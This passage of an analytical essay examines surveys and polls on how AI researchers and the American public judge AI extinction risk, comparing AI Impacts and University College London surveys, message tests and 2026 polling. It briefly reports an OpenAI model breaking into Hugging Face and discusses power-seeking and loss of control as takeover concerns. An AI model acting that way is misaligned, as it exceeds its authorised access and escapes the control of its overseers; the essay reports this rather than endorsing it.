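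Much of the disagreement came from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants were thinking of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The worried participants were also willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps, which the skeptics thought was a poor way to forecast anything. A reader commenting on the forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* warns against assuming that people with strict standards of evidence share the worried person's picture of the world and are making bad choices within it. The debate supports that warning. If someone gives little weight to long theoretical arguments in general, their doubt about AI risk doesn't need a special explanation.

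*Why They Disagree* reaches a similar conclusion from a very different source. Its September 2026 version used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI, including 209 conclusions on existential risk. Optimists and pessimists seldom disagreed about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both thought human extinction unacceptable and largely agreed about current technology, but they disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. The analysis covers only what the guests said, so it can't rule out hidden motives.

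Social influence appeared in both groups in the institute's debate. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants trusted their peers' judgement and would assume that something important had happened if those peers changed their minds. That is a sensible way to use other people's knowledge, but it also means that a whole group may wait for one member to change their mind first.

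Participants disagreed less about what should be done. Several skeptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one argued that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. The Future of Life Institute's *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* quotes an older essay, which joked that both camps wanted "a couple of bright people" to start on the preliminary work. Getting some research done may therefore not require persuading skeptics that catastrophe is likely.

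### Two who changed their minds

Hinton and Bengio both became much more worried in 2023, and each has explained why. Hinton told the *New York Times* that May that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further. In other interviews he gave technical reasons for changing his mind. He had spent years trying to make artificial neural networks more like the brain because he assumed this would improve them. Large language models convinced him that artificial networks might already learn better than brains in some respects. The models had far fewer connections than a brain but held much more general knowledge than any person. Many copies of a model can also share what each has learned almost instantly, whereas people have to explain things to one another.

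ChatGPT and GPT-4 had a similar effect on Bengio, who drastically shortened his forecast for superhuman AI. In an essay that August about the psychology of AI researchers, he recalled that he had known of the arguments for AI risk for years without taking them seriously enough. He thought the arguments were harder to accept because researchers want to feel good about their own work.

Bengio's account is the most direct evidence for Yampolskiy's idea that discomfort causes doubt, but it is one man's memory of an opinion he now considers mistaken. People naturally look for bias in opinions they have given up. Someone who stopped worrying about AI might equally blame their earlier fear on the people around them.

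LeCun's example makes it hard to attribute researchers' doubt to career interest or unfamiliarity. He shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same line of research, had as much reason to think well of it, and saw the same models come out. He has also debated the risk in public for years. Hinton and Bengio concluded that superhuman AI might be close, while LeCun concluded that language models were the wrong way to build it.

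## How many AI researchers doubt the risk

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are only three people, so surveys are a better guide to what the rest of the field thinks. Two of the largest asked very different questions, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In one, the median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5%. In the other, only 3.4% of respondents named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI.

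### The call for more safety research

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, from 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The project ran the fourth in 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

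The first two surveys went to authors from two machine learning conferences. In 2023 Grace's team wrote to everyone it could reach from six venues, about 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, 15% of them answered, compared with about 17% in 2022 and somewhat more than 15% in 2016. The 2024 survey went to "tens of thousands" of people, according to the FAQ, so its 1,580 replies probably mean a response rate below 10%.

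Each survey included a question about how much more or less society should prioritise AI safety research than it did at the time. This covered any research mainly meant to reduce AI's potential risks rather than to make AI more capable.

| Survey | Respondents | Answered this question | Wanted more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 263 | 68% |
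| 2023 | 2,778 | 1,329 | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | – | 72% |

Alexander gives the 2024 figure, and adds that the share would probably be higher now.

Nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT's release, so the open letters of 2023 can't have caused most of it. The 2022 survey closed in early August, almost four months before the release. With only 263 answers, its figure could be off by five or six percentage points, so the small rises since then may be noise. The change may have come even earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors* mentions a separate survey that 524 researchers answered in 2019, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of them already wanted safety to have more priority. That survey described AI safety more broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which may have led more people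 to agree.

The 72% can include researchers who do not fear extinction, since someone who cares only about biased hiring software could also want more safety research. In 2023 half of the respondents saw bias listed as an example of a risk, and they answered in much the same way as the other half. Respondents could also ask for more safety research without having to say what should receive less. But they were judging safety research against its current priority, which changes from year to year. If the subject received more attention in 2024 than in 2016, a steady 70% means that researchers wanted it to have an increasingly high priority.

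### The chance of extinction

In 2023 respondents answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For the first, they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The second was directly about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It came in three versions, and each respondent received one at random.

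| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect is extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| People's inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The last row is odd because its median is twice the median for extinction by AI from any cause, even though losing control of AI is only one of those causes. People tend to answer with round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of the group says 10% or more. That share was 47% in the group asked about any cause and 51% in the group asked about losing control, so a difference of four percentage points doubled the median. Naming a specific cause may also have raised the answers by making the danger easier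 to imagine.

The jump matters for interpreting the 2024 survey. Alexander noted that over half of the respondents put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, so the median was at least 10%, but the share of researchers who are this worried may have grown by only a few points.

The first question is the only one asked in all three surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the median chance given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% each time. In the separate 2019 survey, the median was 2%. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and the open letters brought AI risk to wide attention, the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The conferences that AI Impacts added in 2023 don't seem to explain the fall, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers who published at them held similar opinions to the rest. The median chance given to an extremely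 good outcome also fell, from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022.

### What the doubters doubt

The number of skeptics depends on which kind of doubt one counts. The 2023 survey allows at least four counts.

| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| People's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research | 55% |
| The problem that AI gives people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" is less than very important | 46% |
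| The chance of an extremely bad outcome is below 5% | 42% |
| AI safety research needs no more priority than it has | 30% |

More than half of the field thought other people's fears were mostly confused, but fewer than a third were content with the amount of safety research. At least a quarter must have thought both that the fears were mostly confused and that safety research deserved more priority. They might expect AI to be dangerous for reasons the public hasn't noticed, or might think a small risk is enough to justify more work.

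The second row covers the King Midas problem, which was described to respondents in Stuart Russell's words. Most called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than the others. Their doubt was about timing rather than the danger, and Ord's arguments for starting early address that doubt.

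Respondents also doubted one step in the argument for extinction risk. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The median respondent gave at least an even chance to every trait except taking actions to gain power, which people who fear a takeover usually regard as the main source of the danger.

### One greatest worry

The 3.4% figure comes from a University College London survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related fields on a preprint site since 2020, and emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them in June 2024. Over the next month, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team kept 4,260 responses for analysis.

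The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote a response. The researchers read the answers and sorted them into about 50 categories, assigning up to three categories to an answer that mentioned several things.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
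| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Environment | 1.3% |
| No worries at all | 1.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and call this a corrective to the AI safety community's focus on speculative long-term risks. But no worry came close to a majority, and the most common one drew barely a tenth of the answers. Similarly, 95.5% of researchers don't put bias first and 98.7% don't put the environment first, but nobody would conclude that the field thinks those problems unimportant.

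The 3.4% also leaves out answers that O'Donovan and colleagues put in related categories. Adding alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety and disempowerment brings the total to 12.0%. The true share for the five together must be somewhat lower, because one answer could count in several categories, and all the categories add up to about 137%. Four categories about how people use AI add up to 26.8%, but the researchers report that just under 25% of answers fell into at least one of them. With a similar overlap, the five categories would cover about 11% of answers.

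Even that figure is generous, since not everyone in these categories was thinking of catastrophe. One answer under alignment complained about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it was "aligned with our interests", which could describe a bank's loan software. The 12% is an upper limit on the share whose main worry was advanced AI itself. The share who feared catastrophe could be higher, because some of those who named malicious use may have meant engineered pandemics.

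These answers were closely related to beliefs about AGI. About half the respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, and 5% of them named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more often worried about hype (10% compared with 2%). This fits the idea that many people doubt the risk because they doubt the technology. However, O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI, and the difference doesn't show which belief came first.

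The survey is also better evidence on careers than Field's much smaller one. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also slightly more likely to name job losses as their greatest worry, so they weren't simply defending their products.

### How both results can be true

A group of 100 researchers could all think there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity and a near certainty that criminals will use it to defraud people. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction would be 5%, but all 100 might name criminals as their greatest worry. The median shows how likely researchers think extinction is, not how many rank it as their greatest worry, so a median of 5% is compatible with anywhere from 0% to 100% of them doing so.

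AI Impacts' data support this explanation. In 2023 it also asked how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. Spreading false information came first, with 86% calling for substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion, at 79%. When Grace and colleagues ranked the 11 by extreme concern, a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly came seventh. More than 30% of respondents thought each of the 11 deserved substantial or extreme concern. This question was closer to University College London's and produced a similar order of priorities, but it let people choose more than one worry, and many also chose catastrophe.

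The surveys also suggest that most researchers are optimistic about AI but haven't ruled out disaster. In 2023, 68% of AI Impacts' respondents thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of their respondents thought AI's benefits equaled or outweighed its risks. They cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

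But a 5% chance of losing 8 billion people is equivalent to 400 million expected deaths, and someone who took that seriously would find it hard to worry more about fake news. Some researchers may care less about the danger because they think it is decades away or because they see no way to prevent it. Others may have answered 5% without thinking much about it. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a little" or "very little", which included people who couldn't remember thinking about it, also gave a median of 5%. If people came up with their estimate on the spot, it may not affect what they worry about or choose to work on.

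A person can therefore appear worried in one survey and unworried in the other without being inconsistent. The second survey may be more informative about research priorities, since people's main worries probably influence their choice of project more than a probability they once gave in a questionnaire. But researchers can support a colleague who works on extinction risk without ranking it first themselves, and the large majorities in favor of more safety research suggest that many would.

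### What each team says about the other

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that AI Impacts treats AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that its questions hide how varied and uncertain the researchers' opinions are. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk, and say its framing excludes other ideas of what is worrying.

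The last complaint is not quite fair, given the question about 11 developments. Half of the respondents in 2023 also answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. The complaint about probabilities is stronger. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the same chance of machines being able to do every job at 2116. Since a job consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The first date also depended on the form of the question. Respondents who estimated the probability for given years put the 50% chance 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

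AI Impacts admits that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, but argues that they are still useful because even rough guesses can disprove the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI takes existential risk seriously. It also accepts that respondents may not have had literal extinction in mind, since the questions included severe disempowerment, and that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about other problems.

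Surveys may also overstate very small probabilities, because people who think an event is extremely unlikely may write 1% or 5% when they seldom use smaller numbers. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, participants first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then gave estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that only one experiment has found this effect, and that many of its own respondents gave answers of 10% or more, which are unlikely to mean less than one in a million. This reply is reasonable for the higher answers but less convincing for the 5% median. A survey could settle the matter by giving each format to a different group of AI researchers.

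In late 2025, AI Impacts in turn criticised the London survey for a response rate of 4% against its own 15%, for reporting no effort to reduce or measure response bias, for choosing its population in an unclear way, and for excluding a fifth of the completed surveys. These criticisms are only partly justified. The 15% includes everyone who answered anything, while the 4% includes only the responses that O'Donovan and colleagues kept. On a closer comparison, 7.6% started the London survey and 5.3% finished it, against 15% and 14% for AI Impacts. The 2026 paper by O'Donovan and colleagues also explains how they compiled the list of researchers, and says that they analysed only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box. But AI Impacts did get at least twice as large a share of people to take part, and it did much more to find out who had not responded.

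The two surveys also sampled different populations. The London survey included social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who use it, while AI Impacts invited only researchers who had published at top AI venues. This difference may explain some of the gap in the results, though neither survey can be used to measure how much.

### The people who did not answer

In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Grace (2024) summarised the 2023 results for an online forum, where a reader replied that many unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey. If 15% of those invited replied, and 47% of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, only 7% of the people invited are known to hold that view. The true figure could in principle be anywhere from 7%, if everyone else disagreed, to 92%, if everyone else agreed.

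Both extremes are very unlikely. If the people who did not reply were half as likely to give such a high estimate as those who did, the share in the whole population would be 27%, much lower than 47% but still a large minority.

AI Impacts took several steps to keep worried people from dominating its survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Only 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. Worry about AI can't have drawn them to the survey, so their answers are good evidence that activists did not produce the 5% figure.

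Some groups were less likely to take part. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts concludes that correcting for their underrepresentation would make the field look more worried. Some skeptics stay away on principle, as Dietterich did. In 2024 the project asked non-respondents why they hadn't taken part. Two of the 12 who answered feared that such research would lead to campaigns to slow AI down and draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Refusals like these would make the field look more worried than it is, though the project thinks they are too few to matter much.

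O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection probably affected their survey too. They didn't pay respondents and reported no comparison with the people who didn't reply, so it is hard to say in which direction self-selection skewed the results.

A survey that doesn't guard against self-selection can be badly misleading. Kestin and Soares put an adapted version of AI Impacts' question to the self-selected audience at their Harvard event, and the average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Small changes in wording and the two years between the surveys may explain part of the difference.

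Another weakness of surveying new people each time is that the results may change only because different people answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of experts. This can show whether individuals change their minds, but it can't correct for who agreed to join.

### Specialists in AI risk

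Other recent studies survey people chosen for their expertise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study from MIT, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered, and then answer again. The 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks from AI more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years.

That result is far more alarming than anything from AI Impacts or University College London, but the study can't show how many AI researchers doubt the risk. Of the 272 experts, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and people seldom spend years on a danger they consider imaginary. About 45% worked at universities and only 4% at the companies building the most advanced models. The study is useful for finding out which risks specialists would tackle first, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*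 explains that the experts also judged who should be responsible for each.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is also limited by how its participants were selected. It draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. One would expect the opposite if working for a company made people play down the danger, although company researchers may also be more inclined to believe that their own work will succeed.

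### Slowing down

The large surveys all predate the events of 2026, when AI solved famous mathematical problems and an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Newer evidence is more limited. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI.

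In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected every project equally. Their answers were divided, with 35% preferring slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Only 5% wanted much slower progress.

The two surveys suggest that opinion has moved a long way in three years, but they may not be comparable. AI Impacts asked about AI as a whole, and someone may want faster progress in most of AI while favouring a slowdown at the few companies at the frontier. The current pace is also much faster than it was in 2023, so a person whose ideal speed hasn't changed could have answered "faster" then and "slower" now. A researcher can also want a slowdown because of lost jobs or cyberattacks while thinking extinction very unlikely.

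## What the public believes and how much weight it gives the risk

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI could destroy humanity, but very few name it among the most important issues facing the country. Outright doubt seems less common than believing the danger is real but caring more about other problems.

### How common doubt is

The share of doubters depends heavily on the question. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a survey that YouGov ran for Yahoo News in October 2025. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) gives the results of a campaign group's poll from the same month. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of registered voters by the magazine The Argument. Two more polls followed in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had put extinction in the news. The Express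 Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers the one Public First carried out for *Politico*, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the other.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Subject of the question | Worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% at least somewhat likely | – |
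| Demand Progress | October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Whether people could use AI dangerously in the next few years | 63% yes | 17% no |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely | – |
| Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate | 7% no risk |
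| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 25% not so concerned or not at all |

YouGov's figure is nearly twice The Argument's, but one poll sampled all adults and the other registered voters, and small differences in wording can change results a lot, so it would be wrong to conclude that worry halved in eight months. SmarterArticles makes the opposite mistake in saying that the September warnings "did move the numbers". Public First's 63% is higher than YouGov's 53%, but someone can see a moderate risk of an event without thinking it likely.

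The two September polls are the best guide to how many people doubt the danger. Public First found that 78% saw some risk, so about 15% must have thought it was small. Adding the 7% who saw none gives 22% of adults, close to the 25% who told Quinnipiac they were unconcerned, though only 11% told Quinnipiac they were "not concerned at all". About a quarter of American adults therefore saw little or no danger that month, and perhaps a tenth rejected it completely.

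These answers are hard to compare with AI researchers' median estimate of 5%. A researcher who gives that figure might well call the risk "moderate" or even "significant", as 20% of Public First's respondents did. Another 17% called it "almost certain", which very few researchers would. People also have different dangers in mind. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Some of the 73% who feared for human survival were probably thinking of terrorists rather than a runaway superintelligence.

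Support for halting AI development depends just as much on the options a poll offers. In the Public First poll, 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. Many who chose a pause in the Public First poll might have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option.

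### Skepticism about AI and skepticism about its dangers

Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) sorted scientists and members of the public into groups by their views of AI's risks and benefits together, and classed 25.3% of the public as skeptical, compared with 9.5% of scientists. Someone who expects AI to do little good can count as skeptical while being more afraid of it than most people, so the 25.3% is not the share who doubt that AI is dangerous. It therefore doesn't contradict the polls above, and its closeness to Quinnipiac's 25% is a coincidence.

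Other surveys suggest that the public differs from scientists mainly in being more skeptical of AI's benefits. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate it. By contrast, 87% of the AI researchers in University College London's survey thought the benefits at least equalled the risks.

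In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Respondents were also more likely to say that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind (42%) than that they did (33%). Wealthier people and men were more optimistic.

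Because these figures pool the five countries, they can't show whether Europeans doubt the danger more than Americans do. Europeans may be more comfortable with AI at work, perhaps partly because their labour laws are stronger. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Eurobarometer survey in which more than 60% viewed AI and robots in the workplace positively, though 84% wanted them carefully managed. But people can welcome AI at work and still fear that it will cause human extinction, so this difference would be weak evidence about skepticism of AI risk.

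### Why agreement does not make AI a priority

Agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and members of the public, like AI researchers, can take the risk of extinction seriously and still worry more about something else. Polls reveal salience, meaning how much an issue is on people's minds, only when they force a choice or let people name a problem themselves.

In July 2026, Puck (2026) asked voters to name the most important issue facing the country, and then the second most important. AI was the first choice of 2% and the second choice of another 2%. On the same measure, the cost of living reached 45%, political corruption 30%, and the environment 6%. A year earlier, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey.

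The Argument's poll allows a more direct test, because it asked the same voters about extinction and about their priorities. Twenty-seven percent thought extinction likely, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two, only about 2% did both. That gives

- 2 ÷ 27, or about 7%, of those who thought extinction likely
- 4 ÷ 73, or about 5%, of everyone else

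Both figures are approximate because of rounding, but people who expected AI to end humanity were barely more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue. Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because someone can care a good deal about an issue and still rank it third.

Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their lives. He points out that the voters in his poll opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common. He also thinks opinion could change quickly once people feel the effects, as it did in 2022 after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights. Earlier polls had not shown how much the ruling would hurt Republicans. One of Jain's colleagues worried that only a crisis would make AI salient in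 the same way.

People may also disregard the danger because they can't see how to vote on it. In a July survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. A voter who wants strict rules on AI but sees no difference between the candidates has good reason to vote based on healthcare instead.

### Before and after September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 gave AI far more publicity, but it is unclear how much they raised its importance to the public. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a poll of 1,119 adults, conducted from 8 to 12 October by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC). It found that 35% named AI as one of the most important issues in their vote, which looks like a large increase from the 4% in July.

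Most of the difference may come from how the question was asked. Puck let people name two issues, while the percentages for five issues alone in the October poll add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three. Allowing more answers raises the share for issues that people care about but seldom put first. Healthcare rose from 13% to 69% between the same two polls, though voters already cared about it. AI's share grew by a larger factor, so some real increase is plausible, but only a poll that repeats the same question could confirm it.

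Even in October, AI came far behind the economy, at 85%, and the Iran war, at 64%. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war also led Gallup's survey that month. In that survey, 30% called data centre construction extremely important to their vote. Quinnipiac found that 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. People can object to a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without having any view on extinction.

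Quinnipiac asked one question in both March and September, and the answers changed little. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% thought the reverse. The warnings therefore don't seem to have made people more pessimistic about AI in general, though they may have changed opinions about extinction, which this question did not cover.

Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports on a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or running short of money. Yet 84% of AP-NORC's respondents named the cost of living as one of their most important issues, more than twice as many as named AI. People may fear a future danger more than high prices and still want politicians to deal with prices first.

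SmarterArticles argues that people's behaviour shows the belief in extinction has little force. Its main example is a march of about 300 people past AI companies' London offices in February 2026, which the organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. That is a very small turnout, but the march came before September's warnings, so it can't show how people responded to them. The essay also treats AI's absence from a Gallup list of 16 worries in March as a sign that people weren't worried about it, but Gallup's respondents couldn't choose it.

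### The Seismic Foundation's message test

Trippenbach and colleagues think AI is a low priority for the public partly because campaigners talk about extinction. They openly aim to find messages that will mobilise the public. They accept that AI poses an existential risk, so they have no obvious motive to play it down, but they have an interest in finding that a different campaign would work better.

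They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. A question displayed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. In its simplest form, a message's score is

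score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times. One that people picked as most compelling 1,050 times and as least compelling 700 times would score 0.1.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second to last with most groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

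Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but their method can't show that. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the 18 scores average about zero, and some messages must score below zero even if all of them would persuade people to act. The test shows that Americans found these messages about jobs more compelling than these messages about extinction. Researchers would need a control group like Hoes and Gilardi's to find out whether a message about extinction has any effect.

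Three messages per theme is also a small sample. Without one unpopular sentence about an AI therapist, the mental health theme would have averaged zero rather than below it. The messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, although such weapons could also kill enormous numbers of people. This suggests that vagueness hurt the existential risk messages at least as much as the scale of the disaster did.

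Participants were supposed to pick messages that would make them more likely to sign a petition or contact a politician, but the test did not measure whether they took either action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People may therefore not act on the message they like best.

### Proposed psychological barriers

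Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people. First, people avoid reminders of death, and may defend themselves by rejecting the message or holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. Third, people engage more easily with information that relates to their own experience, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* help people imagine one but can make it seem like fiction.

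The paper takes these ideas from earlier research on other subjects, and the message test did not check any of them. People who had calmly judged extinction unlikely would also have found the messages less compelling. Most people do not seem to reject the message outright, since 53% of adults told YouGov that AI might well destroy humanity. The barriers more plausibly explain why people who accept the danger do little about it.

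Nuclear war is a possible counterexample, because it too is deadly and hard to imagine, yet the television film *The Day After* affected public opinion in 1983. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions still remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. On this view, an AI disaster that people could picture would affect public opinion more than another open letter. Consistent with this, internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the warnings of 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after news stories linked chatbots to suicides.

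### Whose word people take

Few people can judge for themselves whether a language model might one day escape its makers' control. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites research showing that people without technical knowledge understand little about how AI works and rely on metaphors, rough theories of their own and cues from prominent people. Trippenbach and colleagues cite studies going back to the 1940s in which voters were influenced mainly by respected people in their communities, who passed on what they had learned from the media.

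Politicians rely on cues too. Less than two weeks after the extinction statement of May 2023, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that the loudest alarms came from AI's developers and that the world must take them seriously. Fisher and Severini object that this made a divided profession sound united. They also argue that politicians overestimate how much technical knowledge can settle, because experts disagree about whether AGI will transform society mostly due to different beliefs about history and how technology develops. Hinton has said that his worry comes partly from being "mildly depressed".

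If Fisher and Severini are right, public opinion is poor evidence about the size of the risk. However many people worry because Hinton does, or are calm because LeCun is, they add no evidence beyond the two researchers' own judgements.

The public received conflicting signals about AI risk in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called *Terminator* scenarios a distraction from real issues. The heads of several AI companies called for slower progress, while President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction.

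In the Public First poll, 60% of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, against 70% of those who had voted for Kamala Harris. Support for a pause was 44% and 58%, respectively. These gaps are fairly small for American politics, which may suggest that Trump's supporters don't simply follow his view of the risk. But the poll began only two days after his remark, so they had little time to hear it. The gaps may also have existed beforehand.

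In October, concern still crossed party lines. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults in another AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% too slow. Two thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) covers the same poll and reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

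About half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, and only 26% saw the warnings as marketing. Yet in a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in AI leaders. Distrust could make the warnings less believable, but it could also add to the worry, since the same leaders are building the technology.

### Whether public concern reaches research funders

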